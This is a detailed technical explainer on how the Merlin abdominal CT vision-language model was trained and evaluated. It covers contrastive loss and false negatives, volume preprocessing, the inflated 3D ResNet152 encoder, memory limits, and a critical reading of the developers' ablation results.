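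Scan C contributes most of the loss, so it has the largest effect on the next update. Training raises its similarity to "gallstones" and lowers its similarity to "normal". The image encoder can do this by representing the stones more clearly, which is the goal of training.

Merlin was trained in batches of 18 scans, the most that fit in the memory of one 48-gigabyte graphics processor. With 18 scans, random guessing picks the right text 5.6% of the time and gives a loss of 2.89. This batch is very small for contrastive learning; CLIP used batches of 32,768 pairs. A scan showing a rare condition will usually be the only one of its kind in a batch of 18, so the model can match it to its text without learning to distinguish the condition from similar diseases. The developers list larger batches among the most promising improvements.

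### When a "wrong" text is true of the scan

If scans B and C both come with "gallbladder: normal", InfoNCE still treats C's text as a mismatch for B. Machine-learning researchers call such a pair a false negative.

Identical texts in a batch limit how low the loss can go. If two scans have the same text, the text encoder gives both copies the same embedding. Each scan is then equally similar to both copies, so the probability of matching it to its own copy can't exceed one half, and its loss can't fall below ln 2, or 0.69. If 12 of 18 texts in a batch are identical, the minimum loss for those 12 scans is ln 12, or 2.48, not far below the ln 18, or 2.89, that guessing would give.

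Exact duplicates mostly waste comparisons, since a batch with 12 normal gallbladders has only six other descriptions to learn from. The net effect on B's scan is still a pull towards "normal". B's own copy pulls the scan towards the embedding of "gallbladder: normal" with a weight of 1, while all the copies together push it away with a weight equal to the total probability that the model gives them, which can't exceed 1. When the program chooses scans for texts, the two copies push the scores for B and C towards being equal, which is also correct.

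Texts that mean the same thing in different words harm training more. The text encoder can give "gallbladder: normal" and "the gallbladder is unremarkable" different embeddings, and the loss then falls if the image encoder finds some irrelevant feature that separates the two patients. Stanford's shared template limits this problem on the regional steps, because reports describe most normal organs in the same words. The method might work less well at a hospital whose radiologists each phrase things their own way.

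The template helps less on the other half of the steps. Two full reports are almost never identical, even when the patients' abdomens are alike. One of the sample reports calls a liver lesion "stable", a comparison with an earlier scan, and gives the series and image number where the lesion appears. Such details distinguish a report from others but have little to do with what the paired volume shows.

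*Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* (Gao, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), from a Stanford group that includes several of Merlin's developers, shows how this affects training. If m texts in a batch are true of a scan, a model that has learned only medical facts will give each of them a probability of 1/m, and its loss will be at least ln m. Once the loss nears that level, the model can reduce it further only by learning something other than the medical facts, such as a radiologist's wording or a marker in the corner of an X-ray.

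As the theory predicts, Gao and colleagues found that zero-shot performance on chest X-rays rose, peaked and then fell, while the training loss kept improving. An ordinary classifier with the same image encoder showed no such decline, so general overfitting is an unlikely explanation. After the peak, the share of cases in which the model could locate an enlarged heart also fell from 39% to 21%, as its focus shifted from the heart to markers and medical devices. The researchers then reproduced the decline with computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders, where neither medical language nor poor image quality could have caused it. The captions for these pictures overlapped in the same way as radiology reports.

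They also found that larger batches make the problem worse. Suppose a batch has B pairs, and m of its texts are true of a given scan. At the start of training, the ratio of the squared length of the misleading part of the update to that of the useful part is B(m − 1)/(B − m). If a sixth of the texts are true of the scan, the ratio is 2.4 in a batch of 18 and about 200 in a batch of 1,024. Chest X-ray models trained with ordinary contrastive learning at the larger size learned nothing. Merlin's developers used a small batch because they lacked memory, and this may have protected the model. Their hope that larger batches would improve it is reasonable only if someone first deals with the false negatives.

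### Later methods for handling false negatives

The problem was known before Merlin. MedCLIP, a 2022 chest X-ray model that the *Merlin* paper cites, replaced the strict match-or-mismatch target with one based on how similar two cases are in meaning. Merlin's developers did not adopt a remedy. Most of the early ones were for text or two-dimensional images, according to *Multimodal Semantic-Aware Contrastive Learning For False Negative Mitigation in 3D Medical Imaging* (2026).

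fVLM, a CT model from Alibaba's DAMO Academy and Chinese universities, is the closest comparison to Merlin's report splitting. In *Large-scale and Fine-grained Vision-language Pre-training for Enhanced CT Image Understanding*, Shui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divided reports among 36 anatomical structures and used automatic organ outlines to divide the images too. Merlin compares the text about the spleen with an embedding of the whole scan, whereas fVLM compares it with an embedding of the spleen.

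Shui and colleagues point out that dividing reports by organ greatly increases false negatives, because any one organ is normal in most patients, even though only 0.2% of the patients in their dataset were normal in every organ. They treated an organ as normal if the impressions section didn't mention it, and counted all the normal examples of that organ in a batch as matches for one another. For abnormal organs, they trained two models side by side and used each one's similarity scores to soften the other's targets.

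Shui and colleagues measured the effect of each change on a validation set that radiologists had labeled for disease. Ordinary contrastive learning gave an average AUROC of 0.709. Dividing by organ raised it to 0.760, counting normal organs as matches then raised it to 0.787, and adding the paired models raised it to 0.798. The correction for normal organs raised AUROC about half as much as dividing by organ did. Merlin might gain less from this correction, because Shui and colleagues found that their radiologists varied considerably in how they described normal organs, and Stanford's template removes most of that variety.

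Stanford's own correction, which Gao and colleagues call CorLIP, matches texts to scans by facts. A language model first extracts from each report which findings are present or absent. During training, a text matches a scan if all its facts agree with those extracted from the scan's report. If scans B and C both have normal gallbladders, the target for B is one half for its own text and one half for C's, instead of 1 and 0. A longer text with four of five facts correct gets partial credit.

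The researchers tried this on Merlin's CT scans, using Merlin's image encoder and training settings. A model trained only on full reports reached an average AUROC of 0.679 over 30 findings and then lost about five points, so the decline seen in X-rays also occurs in CT. A model trained on single sentences reached 0.758, and adding the correction raised this to 0.793. Most of the improvement came from using shorter texts, which supports the developers' decision to split reports. The experiment does not show how much the correction would improve Merlin itself, which alternates between full reports and regions.

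When matches are defined by facts, a list of findings that does not distinguish left from right will match a text about fluid around the left lung to a patient with fluid around the right one. A very detailed list avoids this, but then few texts match and the false negatives return. The choice of list can also inflate test scores. On chest X-rays, the best score came from a list closely related to the labels in the test, while a more general list did better on data from other hospitals.

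Other groups have tried less direct approaches. *ARC-CT* (2026), a chest CT method, bases the target for each pair on how much the two patients' abnormality labels overlap, measured as the number of findings they share divided by the number that either has. This helps more with patients who have the same diseases than with patients who share normal organs. *SentZero* (2026), a chest X-ray method, adds a second loss to the original. When a sentence from one patient's report also applies to another patient, the second loss pulls only the most relevant patches of the other patient's image towards that sentence.

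*TotalFM* (2026), another CT model, had the opposite problem. Radiologists rarely mentioned normal organs in its source reports, and about 60% of the organ descriptions concerned disease. Its developers assumed that any organ missing from a report was normal and added about 110,000 template sentences describing such organs as normal, choosing at random from several wordings. These sentences supply the normal examples that Stanford's template provides automatically, but sentences with the same meaning and different wording cause problems in ordinary contrastive learning.

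### Multi-task and staged training

The developers tried two ways of combining the codes and the reports. The released model uses multi-task training, which works on both at once. Each step runs as follows:

1. The program loads 18 scans with their phenotype labels and either their full findings sections or the text for one region.
2. The image encoder processes each scan once and produces both a set of phenotype probabilities and a 512-number embedding.
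3. The text encoder produces an embedding for each text.
4. The program calculates binary cross-entropy from the probabilities and InfoNCE from the embeddings, and combines the two losses.
5. It adjusts both encoders to reduce the combined loss.

InfoNCE and the phenotype labels both contribute to every update of the image encoder. The text encoder learns only from InfoNCE, because the phenotype labels involve no text. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, started at 0.00001 and followed a schedule that would have reached zero after 300 passes through the data. After 100 passes, it was still three quarters of its starting value.

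Staged training begins with the diagnosis codes alone. The first stage has no text encoder, which frees enough memory for batches of 22 scans, and its initial learning rate is ten times that of the second stage. The second stage adds the reports and uses the same settings as multi-task training.

A neural network can lose what it learned from one task when it trains on another, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. To prevent this, the developers kept the phenotype loss in the second stage with a low weight. The second stage is therefore also multi-task training, and the two procedures differ mainly in the order and emphasis they give to diagnosis codes and reports. Multi-task training performed better in the developers' experiments.

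The phenotype loss for one scan doesn't depend on any other scan, so a program can process a few scans at a time and add up the gradients to get the effect of a large batch. InfoNCE compares each scan with every text in the batch, so it needs all the embeddings together. The limit of 18 scans per batch therefore mainly hinders learning from reports.

### What the codes and the reports each supply

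Reports describe what is in the image much better than diagnosis codes do. The report on the Whipple patient mentions a probable haematoma measuring 8.5 by 1.6 by 4.9 cm in front of the right kidney. No phenotype records a haematoma's size or exact position. Radiologists can also express doubt in a report. In the other sample report, the radiologist called a liver lesion too small to characterise but probably a cyst, and a label of 0 or 1 cannot convey that uncertainty.

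Diagnosis codes add diagnoses that doctors made without the scan, such as high blood pressure and diabetes. These diseases can change the blood vessels, the kidneys and the distribution of fat, so learning to recognize such changes may help a model predict who will develop a chronic disease. Codes also label every scan for the same 1,692 diagnoses, which makes them easier to learn from than prose.

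The diagnosis codes and the reports sometimes make up for each other's mistakes. The Whipple patient's codes very probably include the disease that led to the operation, which would counter the template's "pancreas: normal" when the image encoder is trained. A gallstone that nobody coded still appears in the report if the radiologist noticed it. But if the radiologist overlooked a disease and no doctor diagnosed it, it is missing from both records, and Merlin is trained as if the patient did not have it.

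## How the model processes a whole CT volume

Merlin's image encoder processes a whole CT volume in one pass, as a block of 224 by 224 by 160 numbers. Volumes vary in size, spacing and orientation, so a program first converts each one to this format. The conversion removes more than nine tenths of the numbers in a typical scan.

### Converting scans to a fixed grid

CT files can store the same anatomy in different orientations, so the program rearranges every volume so that the first axis runs from the patient's left to right, the second from back to front, and the third from feet to head.

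It then resamples the volume to a spacing of 1.5 mm within each slice and 3 mm between slices. At this spacing, a spleen 12 cm long from top to bottom spans 40 slices in any patient, which should help the encoder recognise an enlarged one. Bilinear interpolation computes each new value as a weighted average of the nearest original values. If the original slices are 1 mm apart, each new slice draws on at most two of them, so at least a third of the originals are unused unless the program smooths the volume first. The developers mention no smoothing. Resampling therefore loses much of the advantage of choosing the series with the most slices.

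Next, the program limits the Hounsfield values to the range from −1000 to 1000 and rescales them to run from 0 to 1:

x = (HU + 1000) / 2000

Air becomes 0 and water 0.5. Only very dense materials, such as metal implants and some bone, exceed the upper limit. The wide range keeps lung, fat, soft tissue and bone distinct, but it leaves only small numerical differences between soft tissues, which the encoder has to learn to amplify. A liver at 100 HU becomes 0.55, and a tumour in it at 60 HU becomes 0.53. Radiologists usually view the abdomen in a window about 400 HU wide, where the same difference would cover a tenth of the grey scale.

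Finally, the program pads short dimensions with zeros and crops long ones around the centre. The table shows how an example scan with Merlin's average number of slices changes at each step, assuming pixels 0.75 mm wide and slices 1 mm apart.

| | Grid | Extent (mm) | Voxels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 512 × 512 × 416 | 384 × 384 × 416 | 109 million |
| After resampling | 256 × 256 × 139 | 384 × 384 × 416 | 9.1 million |
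| After cropping and padding | 224 × 224 × 160 | 336 × 336 × 480 | 8.0 million |

"Whole volume" therefore means roughly the whole extent of the scan at reduced resolution. The 480 mm length covers most abdominal exams, but many adults are wider than 336 mm, so cropping removes part of their flanks. For *Resolution Meets Reduction*, Suprijadi, Stock and colleagues (2026) reused Merlin's encoder at the German Cancer Research Center and widened its input to 256 by 256 pixels, or 384 mm, to cover enough of the body.

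Padding could also teach the encoder to use a scan's length as a clue to the diagnosis, because shorter scans get more blank slices than the 21 added to the example scan. Kartika, Ma and Cheng (2026), a group in Taiwan, ran into this problem when adapting Merlin to detect liver cancer. In a corrected version of their study, *Efficient Self-Supervised Adaptation of 3D Abdominal Vision-Language Model*, they cropped the scans around the liver and stretched them to 160 slices instead of padding them, and their scores fell. Merlin's own training data could contain a similar shortcut, since the exams include scans of the abdomen, the pelvis or both, but the developers report no test for it.

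The developers also tried image augmentation, which randomly alters training images so that a model doesn't rely on incidental details. A mild version changed the zoom, noise and brightness, and a stronger one added rotations and left-right flips. Both made zero-shot classification significantly worse, the stronger one more so. The developers suggest this happened because the altered images no longer matched their reports. Flips certainly cause this problem, since a kidney described as "left" in the report then appears on the right. The developers therefore trained Merlin on unaltered images.

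Other researchers have adopted the same format. *Astra* (2026), a report-writing model, uses it when passing abdominal scans to Merlin's encoder, and *CT-IDP* (2026) uses it for an unrelated image model trained on Merlin's dataset.

### What the lower resolution may blur

Each voxel in Merlin's grid covers 6.75 cubic millimetres, 12 times the volume of a voxel in the example scan. The table shows how many voxels a round object would fill.

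| Diameter | Example original scan | Merlin's grid |
|---|---|---|
| 3 mm | 25 | 2 |
| 5 mm | 116 | 10 |
| 10 mm | 931 | 78 |
| 20 mm | 7,447 | 621 |

A 3 mm kidney stone or gallstone may be reduced to a slightly bright voxel or two. Small bubbles of free air, which can indicate a perforated bowel, may also shrink to a voxel or two. Diagnosing appendicitis depends on small differences in size. Doctors often treat an appendix more than 6 mm wide as suspicious, and 6 mm is only four pixels. An enlarged spleen, a large pleural effusion or a missing gallbladder should still be obvious.

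Merlin's results at an outside hospital fit this pattern. The *Merlin* paper reports high scores there for large or conspicuous findings and lower scores for appendicitis, enlarged lymph nodes, metastatic disease and free air. Resolution can't be the whole explanation, because the lower-scoring findings are also harder for people to recognise, and 98% of that hospital's scans originally had slices thicker than 3 mm.

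### Three-dimensional convolution and inflated weights

The image encoder is a convolutional network, which slides small filters over an image. A 3 × 3 filter multiplies nine neighbouring values by nine weights and adds the results. The total is high where the image matches the filter's pattern, such as an edge. A 3 × 3 × 3 filter does the same with 27 values from three neighbouring slices.

A 3D filter can help to separate structures that look alike on a single slice. For example, a blood vessel running along the body and a swollen lymph node can both appear as round grey spots, but the vessel continues through the next slices and the node soon ends.

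3D networks are harder to train than 2D ones because their filters have more weights, as *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (2017) notes about models for video, where time is the third dimension. In *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?* (2017), João Carreira and Andrew Zisserman reused existing 2D networks by copying each 2D filter N times along the new dimension and dividing the weights by N, a procedure called inflation.

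Suppose a 2D filter has a weight of 0.6 at some position. Inflating it to a depth of three gives it a weight of 0.2 at that position in each of three slices. If the image value there is 0.5 in all three slices, the contribution is 3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3, the same as 0.6 × 0.5 in the 2D network. If the slices differ, the result is the average of what the 2D filter would have given for each. An inflated network therefore starts as a 2D network that averages neighbouring slices, and training can then change the weights for each slice independently.

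Merlin uses an inflated (3D) version of ResNet152, a 152-layer network pretrained on more than a million labelled photographs from ImageNet. Filters for edges and textures are useful for both photographs and CT scans, although the images otherwise have little in common. Starting from the pretrained weights worked better than starting from random ones in the developers' experiments.

Kartika and colleagues report that the image encoder has 121,882,204 weights, which allows a check of its design. A standard ResNet152 has 58.1 million weights without its final ImageNet classifier. Inflating all its 3 × 3 filters, and the 7 × 7 filters of the first layer, to a depth of three adds 59.2 million. Single-layer outputs for the 1,692 phenotypes and the 512-number embedding add another 4.5 million. Before rounding, these sum to exactly the reported figure. The counts match only if the first layer has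 three input channels, as for the red, green and blue of a photograph, so the single-channel CT volume is presumably copied into all three.

### From 8 million voxels to 2,048 numbers

As a volume passes through the network, the grid becomes coarser and each position holds more numbers, called features. The final size below comes from the *Merlin* paper, and the intermediate sizes follow from ResNet152's standard design and Merlin's settings.

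| After | Grid | Features per position |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 224 × 224 × 160 | 1 |
| First convolution | 112 × 112 × 160 | 64 |
| Max pooling | 56 × 56 × 80 | 64 |
| Stage 1 | 56 × 56 × 80 | 256 |
| Stage 2 | 28 × 28 × 40 | 512 |
| Stage 3 | 14 × 14 × 20 | 1,024 |
| Stage 4 | 7 × 7 × 10 | 2,048 |

Max pooling keeps only the highest value in each small neighbourhood. The four stages contain most of the 152 layers, grouped into blocks. Each block adds its result to its input, which makes such a deep network easier to train.

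A filter's stride is how far it moves at each step. The first convolution has a stride of 2 within each slice, which halves the width and height, but a stride of 1 from slice to slice, which keeps all 160 levels. With a stride of 2 in every direction, the final grid would have five levels instead of ten.

The 7 × 7 × 10 grid has 490 positions, spaced 48 mm apart in each direction. Each position draws on a region of the scan much wider than 48 mm, so neighboring regions overlap. The model averages over all the positions to get 2,048 numbers for the entire volume, and the two output layers use these numbers to calculate the phenotype probabilities and the embedding.

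Averaging can also lose a small finding. If a feature is active at only one of the 490 positions, its average is 1/490 of its value there. For report writing, the developers skip averaging and give the language model the features from all 490 positions.

### Tests of different encoders

The developers compared several encoders by training each on the phenotypes but not the reports. They chose this task because it is simple and averaging over hundreds of phenotypes gives a stable score. ConvNeXt is a newer type of convolutional network with larger filters. The Swin Transformer divides an image into patches and compares patches within local windows. The second column gives the depth of the first layer's filters and their stride from slice to slice.

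| Encoder | Depth / stride | Average AUROC | Phenotypes with AUROC above 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin Transformer | 4 / 4 | 0.736 | 52 |
| ConvNeXt-T (smallest) | 7 / 2 | 0.768 | 115 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 7 / 2 | 0.761 | 105 |
| ConvNeXt-B (largest) | 7 / 2 | 0.773 | 132 |
| ConvNeXt-B, shallower filters | 3 / 2 | 0.789 | 180 |
| ResNet50 | 3 / 1 | 0.798 | 226 |
| ResNet152 | 7 / 2 | 0.798 | 221 |
| ResNet152 | 3 / 2 | 0.798 | 221 |
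| ResNet152 | 3 / 1 | 0.801 | 235 |

ResNet152 with a stride of 1 scored slightly higher than the other designs. Reducing its stride from 2 to 1 raised AUROC by 0.003, as did increasing the number of layers from 50 to 152. The developers give no confidence intervals for these designs, but the finished model's interval is ±0.004, so differences of 0.003 could easily be due to chance. The developers' statement that performance "consistently improves" with model size is too strong, since ConvNeXt-S scored below the smaller ConvNeXt-T.

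Filter depth mattered more for ConvNeXt, where reducing it from seven slices to three throughout the network raised AUROC by 0.016. Inflation may be part of the reason, because copying a filter across seven slices works best when those slices are nearly identical. At 3 mm spacing, the first and last are 18 mm apart, far enough for the anatomy to change considerably.

The Swin Transformer's low score is weak evidence against transformers. Memory limits kept it to 3 million weights, about a fortieth as many as Merlin's encoder has. It was also pretrained differently, by filling in hidden parts of images, and its first layer reduced the volume to patches of 4 × 4 × 4 voxels. Any of these differences could have lowered the score. The comparison does show that ResNet152 was a sensible choice for the hardware and data the developers had. They say a larger dataset might call for a different architecture.

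### Training on one graphics processor

Merlin trained for about 160 hours on one NVIDIA A6000, a graphics processor with 48 gigabytes of memory. It made 100 passes through the training data, each with 852 batches of 18 scans, so each batch took about 6.8 seconds. The longest single run in Suprijadi and colleagues' study used a total of about 240 processor-hours across several H100s, which are much faster than the A6000, even though its image encoder was already trained and stayed frozen.

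Memory was the main constraint. The weights of both encoders and the extra values needed to update them take up only about 4 gigabytes, but the intermediate results take far more. The first convolution alone produces 128 million numbers per scan, or 4.6 gigabytes for a batch of 18, even at 16 bits each. A simple training program would keep every layer's results until it had calculated the updates.

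The developers used two standard techniques to save memory. Mixed precision stores many of the numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, which halves the space they need. Gradient checkpointing keeps the results of only some layers and recalculates the others when needed, which takes longer. With both techniques, 18 scans fit in the processor's memory at once.

Choosing a convolutional network also helped. Merlin's input divides into 125,440 patches of 4 × 4 × 4 voxels, and a transformer that compared every patch with every other would need almost 16 billion comparisons per layer. Swin avoids most of these by comparing patches only within local windows, but the developers could still fit only a very small version of it.

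On one processor, higher resolution leaves memory for fewer scans per batch. The chest CT model CT-CLIP uses a spacing of 0.75 × 0.75 × 1.5 mm, according to *Astra*. At that spacing, Merlin's volumes would have eight times as many voxels over the same extent, and a batch could hold only about two. Contrastive training would then consist of matching each scan to one of two reports. At the full resolution of the example scan, only one volume would fit, so there would be no mismatched report to compare it with.

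The developers expect higher resolution and larger batches to improve Merlin. The case for higher resolution looks stronger, because unmodified contrastive learning had trouble with large batches in chest X-ray experiments by Gao and colleagues. Increasing the resolution should stop helping once it matches that of the original scan. Scanning in thinner slices wouldn't necessarily extend the benefit, because thinner slices are noisier.

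Suprijadi and colleagues used Merlin's dataset to test how image resolution affects report generation with two other image encoders. They fixed the amount of image data passed to the language model and compared five ways of compressing finer images to fit. Curia, an encoder that processes slices at 512 × 512 pixels, gave the best result. With one compression method, keeping 64 levels along the body instead of 8 raised Curia's average F1 over 30 findings from 0.444 to 0.490 and markedly improved detection of gallstones and kidney cysts.

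But finer input raised the score in only three of the nine combinations of encoder and compression method where it changed the data, and lowered it in the other six. In the worst case, F1 fell from 0.426 to 0.334. Higher resolution would therefore probably help Merlin with small findings only if the later layers preserved the extra detail. Its current encoder reduces every scan to 490 positions.

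## Experiments on the sources of supervision and the amount of data

Merlin's developers ran ablation experiments, training the model several times with one part of the method removed or changed each time. Most of the model's performance came from the reports, and the diagnosis codes added little. For zero-shot classification, splitting the reports and starting from ImageNet weights both mattered more than the codes.

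### Results of the ablations

The table gives the scores in the *Merlin* paper. Zero-shot F1 is averaged over 30 findings, and phenotype AUROC over 691 phenotypes. Retrieval is the share of scans for which the model picks the right findings section out of 64 (1.6% by chance). The last two columns give the average AUROC for predicting six chronic diseases within five years, after fine-tuning on all the available labels or on a tenth of them. A dash means the test doesn't apply or the paper gives no exact figure.

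| Training | Zero-shot F1 | Phenotype AUROC | Retrieval | Five-year, all labels | Five-year, 10% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codes and reports together (Merlin) | 0.741 | 0.812 | 0.696 | 0.757 | 0.708 |
| Together, without report splitting | 0.656 | 0.814 | 0.726 | 0.757 | – |
| Together, from random weights | 0.698 | 0.786 | 0.583 | – | – |
| Codes first, then reports | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.561 | – | – |
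| Codes first, without report splitting | 0.669 | 0.804 | 0.547 | – | – |
| Reports only | 0.730 | – | 0.692 | 0.758 | – |
| Codes only | – | 0.801 | – | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| ImageNet weights, no CT pretraining | – | – | – | 0.71 | 0.68 |

A model trained only on codes has no text encoder, so it can't do zero-shot classification or retrieval. A model trained only on reports has no phenotype output, but the developers could have trained a linear probe on its embeddings to predict phenotypes. This is the most useful experiment missing from the table, because it would have shown how much of what a model learns from codes it can also learn from reports.

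### What the codes add to the reports

Adding the codes to the reports raised zero-shot F1 from 0.730 (95% CI 0.714 to 0.744) to 0.741 (95% CI 0.727 to 0.755). The intervals overlap for more than half their length, though that alone doesn't rule out a real difference. If the two scores were independent, the gap would be about one standard error, and chance would produce a gap at least that large roughly 30% of the time.

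The developers tested both models on the same scans, so a scan-by-scan comparison would be more sensitive, but they don't report one. The intervals also reflect only the choice of test scans. Two training runs with identical settings usually produce slightly different scores, and the developers report a single score for each variant. This variation between runs could easily account for a gap of 0.011 on its own.

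Adding the codes barely changed retrieval (0.692 without them, 0.696 with them) or five-year prediction (0.758 without, 0.757 with). The five-year result is more surprising, because the codes should have helped most with predicting chronic disease.

There is better evidence that reports help a model predict codes. Phenotype AUROC rose from 0.801 with codes alone to 0.812 with codes and reports, and the interval around the second figure is only ±0.004. The improvement was smaller on AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends more on the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct. A random model would score about 0.031, the prevalence. Adding reports raised the trained model's AUPRC from 0.140 to 0.142, but for the rarest quarter of the phenotypes it fell from 0.054 to 0.050.

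The developers write that training on both the reports and the codes is better than training on either alone. The numbers better support their other statement, that the reports account for most of the gain and the codes may not be worth the added complexity where they are hard to obtain.

A hospital that has already organized its codes loses little by including them, and it also gets a phenotype classifier. Outside groups apparently can't get Stanford's codes, but a model trained on the reports alone should come close to Merlin on everything except predicting phenotypes.

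### Codes alone and codes first

Pretraining on codes alone gave mixed results in the five-year test. When fine-tuned with all the labels, the codes-only network scored 0.73, against 0.71 for a network that started from ImageNet weights and had seen no CT scans before fine-tuning. With a tenth of the labels, the codes-only network scored 0.62 and the ImageNet one 0.68. The second result is poor for the codes because pretraining is supposed to help most when labels are few.

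The small-label result is also very noisy, because a tenth of the labels included only 9 to 20 positive patients per disease. For hypertension, with 11 positives, the codes-only network had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. For ischaemic heart disease, with 9 positives, it reached 0.75 and beat Merlin's 0.70. The published intervals don't include the variation from training on a different sample of patients, which is probably larger than any variation they do include.

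With all the labels, adding reports to the codes helped most for osteoporosis, raising AUROC from 0.68 to 0.80. The reports have a section on the bones, and radiologists sometimes mention thin bone or old fractures that nobody has yet entered as a diagnosis. No CT pretraining helped for diabetes, even though it was one of the phenotypes in the training labels. Merlin and the codes-only network both scored 0.72, compared with 0.74 for a network trained from random weights.

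Staged training, which starts with the codes and adds the reports later, did well on zero-shot classification (0.735) but badly on retrieval. It picked the right findings section 56.1% of the time, compared with 69.2% for training on reports alone. A network that started from random weights reached 58.3%, so for retrieval the first stage on codes was no better a starting point than random weights.

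One possible reason is that the first stage used a learning rate ten times higher than the second and may have overwritten much of what the network had learned from ImageNet. Another is that predicting phenotypes from the codes may have trained the network to ignore differences between patients with the same diagnosis, which it needs to match a scan to one report out of 64. The experiments can't separate the two explanations, because the learning rate and the order of training changed together.

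### Using the timing of later diagnoses

Merlin's codes come from the same visit as the scan. A patient's record usually continues for years afterwards, and a condition diagnosed later may already be faintly visible in the image. In *Time-to-Event Pretraining for 3D Medical Imaging* (2024), Huo, Fries and colleagues at Stanford, including Blankemeier and Chaudhari, trained networks to predict when later events would occur.

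They used 18,945 chest CT scans linked to an average of five years of later records. From those records they chose 8,192 kinds of event, including diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions. For each one, the network estimates a hazard, the rate at which the event occurs among patients who haven't yet had it. The hazard λ_p is constant within each of eight periods. The probability of reaching time t without the event is

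S(t) = exp(−Σ_p λ_p t_p)

where t_p is the time spent in period p up to t. If the record ends at t with no event, the loss is −ln S(t). If the event happens at t, the loss is −ln[λ S(t)], where λ is the hazard at that moment.

Suppose the network predicts a hazard of 0.1 per year for a patient's first two years and 0.2 per year after that. The probability of three years without the event is exp(−0.4), or 0.67. If the record ends at three years with no event, the loss is 0.40. If the event happens at three years, the loss is −ln(0.2 × 0.67), or 2.01, and training raises the hazard for similar scans.

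The formula can therefore use patients whose records end early. If a patient's records end after three years without a diagnosis, the correct yes-or-no label for "diagnosed within five years" is unknown, so Merlin's five-year task had to exclude such patients.

Huo and colleagues also trained networks on the same 8,192 kinds of event but counted only events from the visit when the scan was taken, which is close to what Merlin does. The table gives averages of the published AUROCs for an inflated ResNet152, the type of image encoder Merlin uses. The seven predictions cover death, readmission and pulmonary hypertension (high pressure in the lung arteries) up to a year ahead, and the eight diagnostic tasks cover blood clots in the lungs and strain on the heart.

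| Further training on chest CT | Predicting later events | Diagnosing current disease |
|---|---|---|
| None (ImageNet weights) | 0.545 | 0.636 |
| Labels for the study's own eight test outcomes | 0.622 | 0.637 |
| Events from the same visit | 0.604 | 0.647 |
| Timing of later events | 0.717 | 0.638 |

Training on same-visit events improved prediction somewhat and diagnosis hardly at all, which agrees with the small contribution of codes in Merlin's ablations. Training on the timing of later events improved prediction about three times as much. Part of that improvement may come from the number of labels, since the later records supplied about three times as many per scan. The test questions also concerned later events, so they resembled these labels more than the same-visit ones.

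Huo and colleagues also tried Merlin's image encoder as a starting point, and it did about as well as the plain ImageNet weights. They used chest scans, which puts Merlin at a slight disadvantage because it was trained on abdominal scans. Still, the results suggest that Merlin's developers could have made better use of the diagnosis codes. Their hospital holds the patients' later records, which they used for the five-year test.

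### Why report splitting helps one task and hurts another

Leaving out report splitting lowered zero-shot F1 more than any other change did, from 0.741 to 0.656, and the confidence intervals are far apart. The lower score is just below the 0.67 that a model would get by always answering "yes", so without splitting the model was of little practical use for zero-shot classification.

The unsplit model's image encoder was no worse than Merlin's. The model predicted phenotypes slightly better than Merlin (0.814 against 0.812, with an AUPRC of 0.153 against 0.142) and did equally well in the five-year test. Its weakness must therefore be mostly in how it relates scans to short phrases, which its text encoder had not seen in training.

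F1 also exaggerates this kind of failure. If a model's similarity scores lean slightly toward the "absent" phrases for every scan, it misses many positives and its F1 drops sharply, even if it ranks the scans well. This is probably only part of the explanation, because Gao and colleagues measured AUROC in their CT experiments and shorter texts helped there too.

Splitting lowered Merlin's retrieval score from 0.726 to 0.696. The developers argue that training works best when its text resembles the test text, and retrieval uses whole findings sections. That is reasonable, but splitting also lowered the score for retrieving impressions sections, from 0.275 to 0.253, and neither model was trained on those. A simpler explanation for both drops may be that Merlin trains on single regions in half its steps, so it trains on each full report only half as often as the unsplit model.

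With staged training, splitting slightly improved retrieval, from 0.547 to 0.561. In a test of about 5,100 scans, that difference could be due to chance, but the drop in the multi-task models probably isn't. The general claim that splitting hurts retrieval is based on one pair of models.

*Generalist foundation models from a multimodal dataset for 3D computed tomography*, the CT-CLIP paper, compares the findings and impressions sections of radiology reports as training text for chest CT. Findings alone worked better than impressions alone, and the two together worked best. Merlin trained on findings only. Including the impressions might have improved it a little, but they could then no longer have served as unfamiliar text for testing.

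Reports also contain information that contrastive learning uses poorly. *RadFinder*, a CT model pretrained on 159,000 scan-report pairs that include Merlin's dataset, adds two training tasks. One uses disease labels as prompts, and the other trains the model to find the height in the scan that a piece of report text refers to. Some of Stanford's reports give these positions as image numbers, which Merlin's text encoder processes like any other words.

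### Pretraining on images without text

A model can also learn from scans without codes or reports. The developers pretrained two 3D networks this way. One was an inflated ResNet152 like Merlin's, and the other was SwinUNETR, a transformer designed for outlining organs. Both trained on random pieces of the CT volumes by filling in missing regions, matching two altered versions of the same piece and predicting how far a piece had been rotated.

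The *Merlin* paper reports that, with a linear probe on frozen encoders, image-only 3D models averaged 41.1% lower F1 than Merlin on 30 findings and 35.8% lower AUROC on phenotypes. These averages include 3D models trained from scratch.

The paper's percentages are misleadingly worded. It describes the F1 scores of models that read single slices, about 0.42, as 54.7% lower than Merlin's 0.641, but they are about a third lower. The developers evidently divided the difference by the weaker model's score, so the percentages show how much higher Merlin scored. On that reading, the image-only models had an average F1 of about 0.45 and, if Merlin's phenotype AUROC in this test was close to its usual 0.81, an AUROC of about 0.60.

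The gap shrank when the developers fine-tuned all the weights. The image-only models were then 8.1% behind in F1 and 5.3% behind in AUROC. SwinUNETR accounts for much of the remaining gap, as the ResNets were only 3.5% behind in F1. Image-only pretraining raised the ResNet's F1 by just 1.8%.

The linear probe gives Merlin an advantage over the image-only encoders because the probe's labels come from the same reports and codes that Merlin learned from, on the same 15,331 training scans. In full fine-tuning, every network learns from the labels, so the remaining difference is a fairer measure of how much Merlin's pretraining helps someone who already has 15,331 labelled scans. The linear probe is more relevant to someone who lacks the resources to retrain an encoder.

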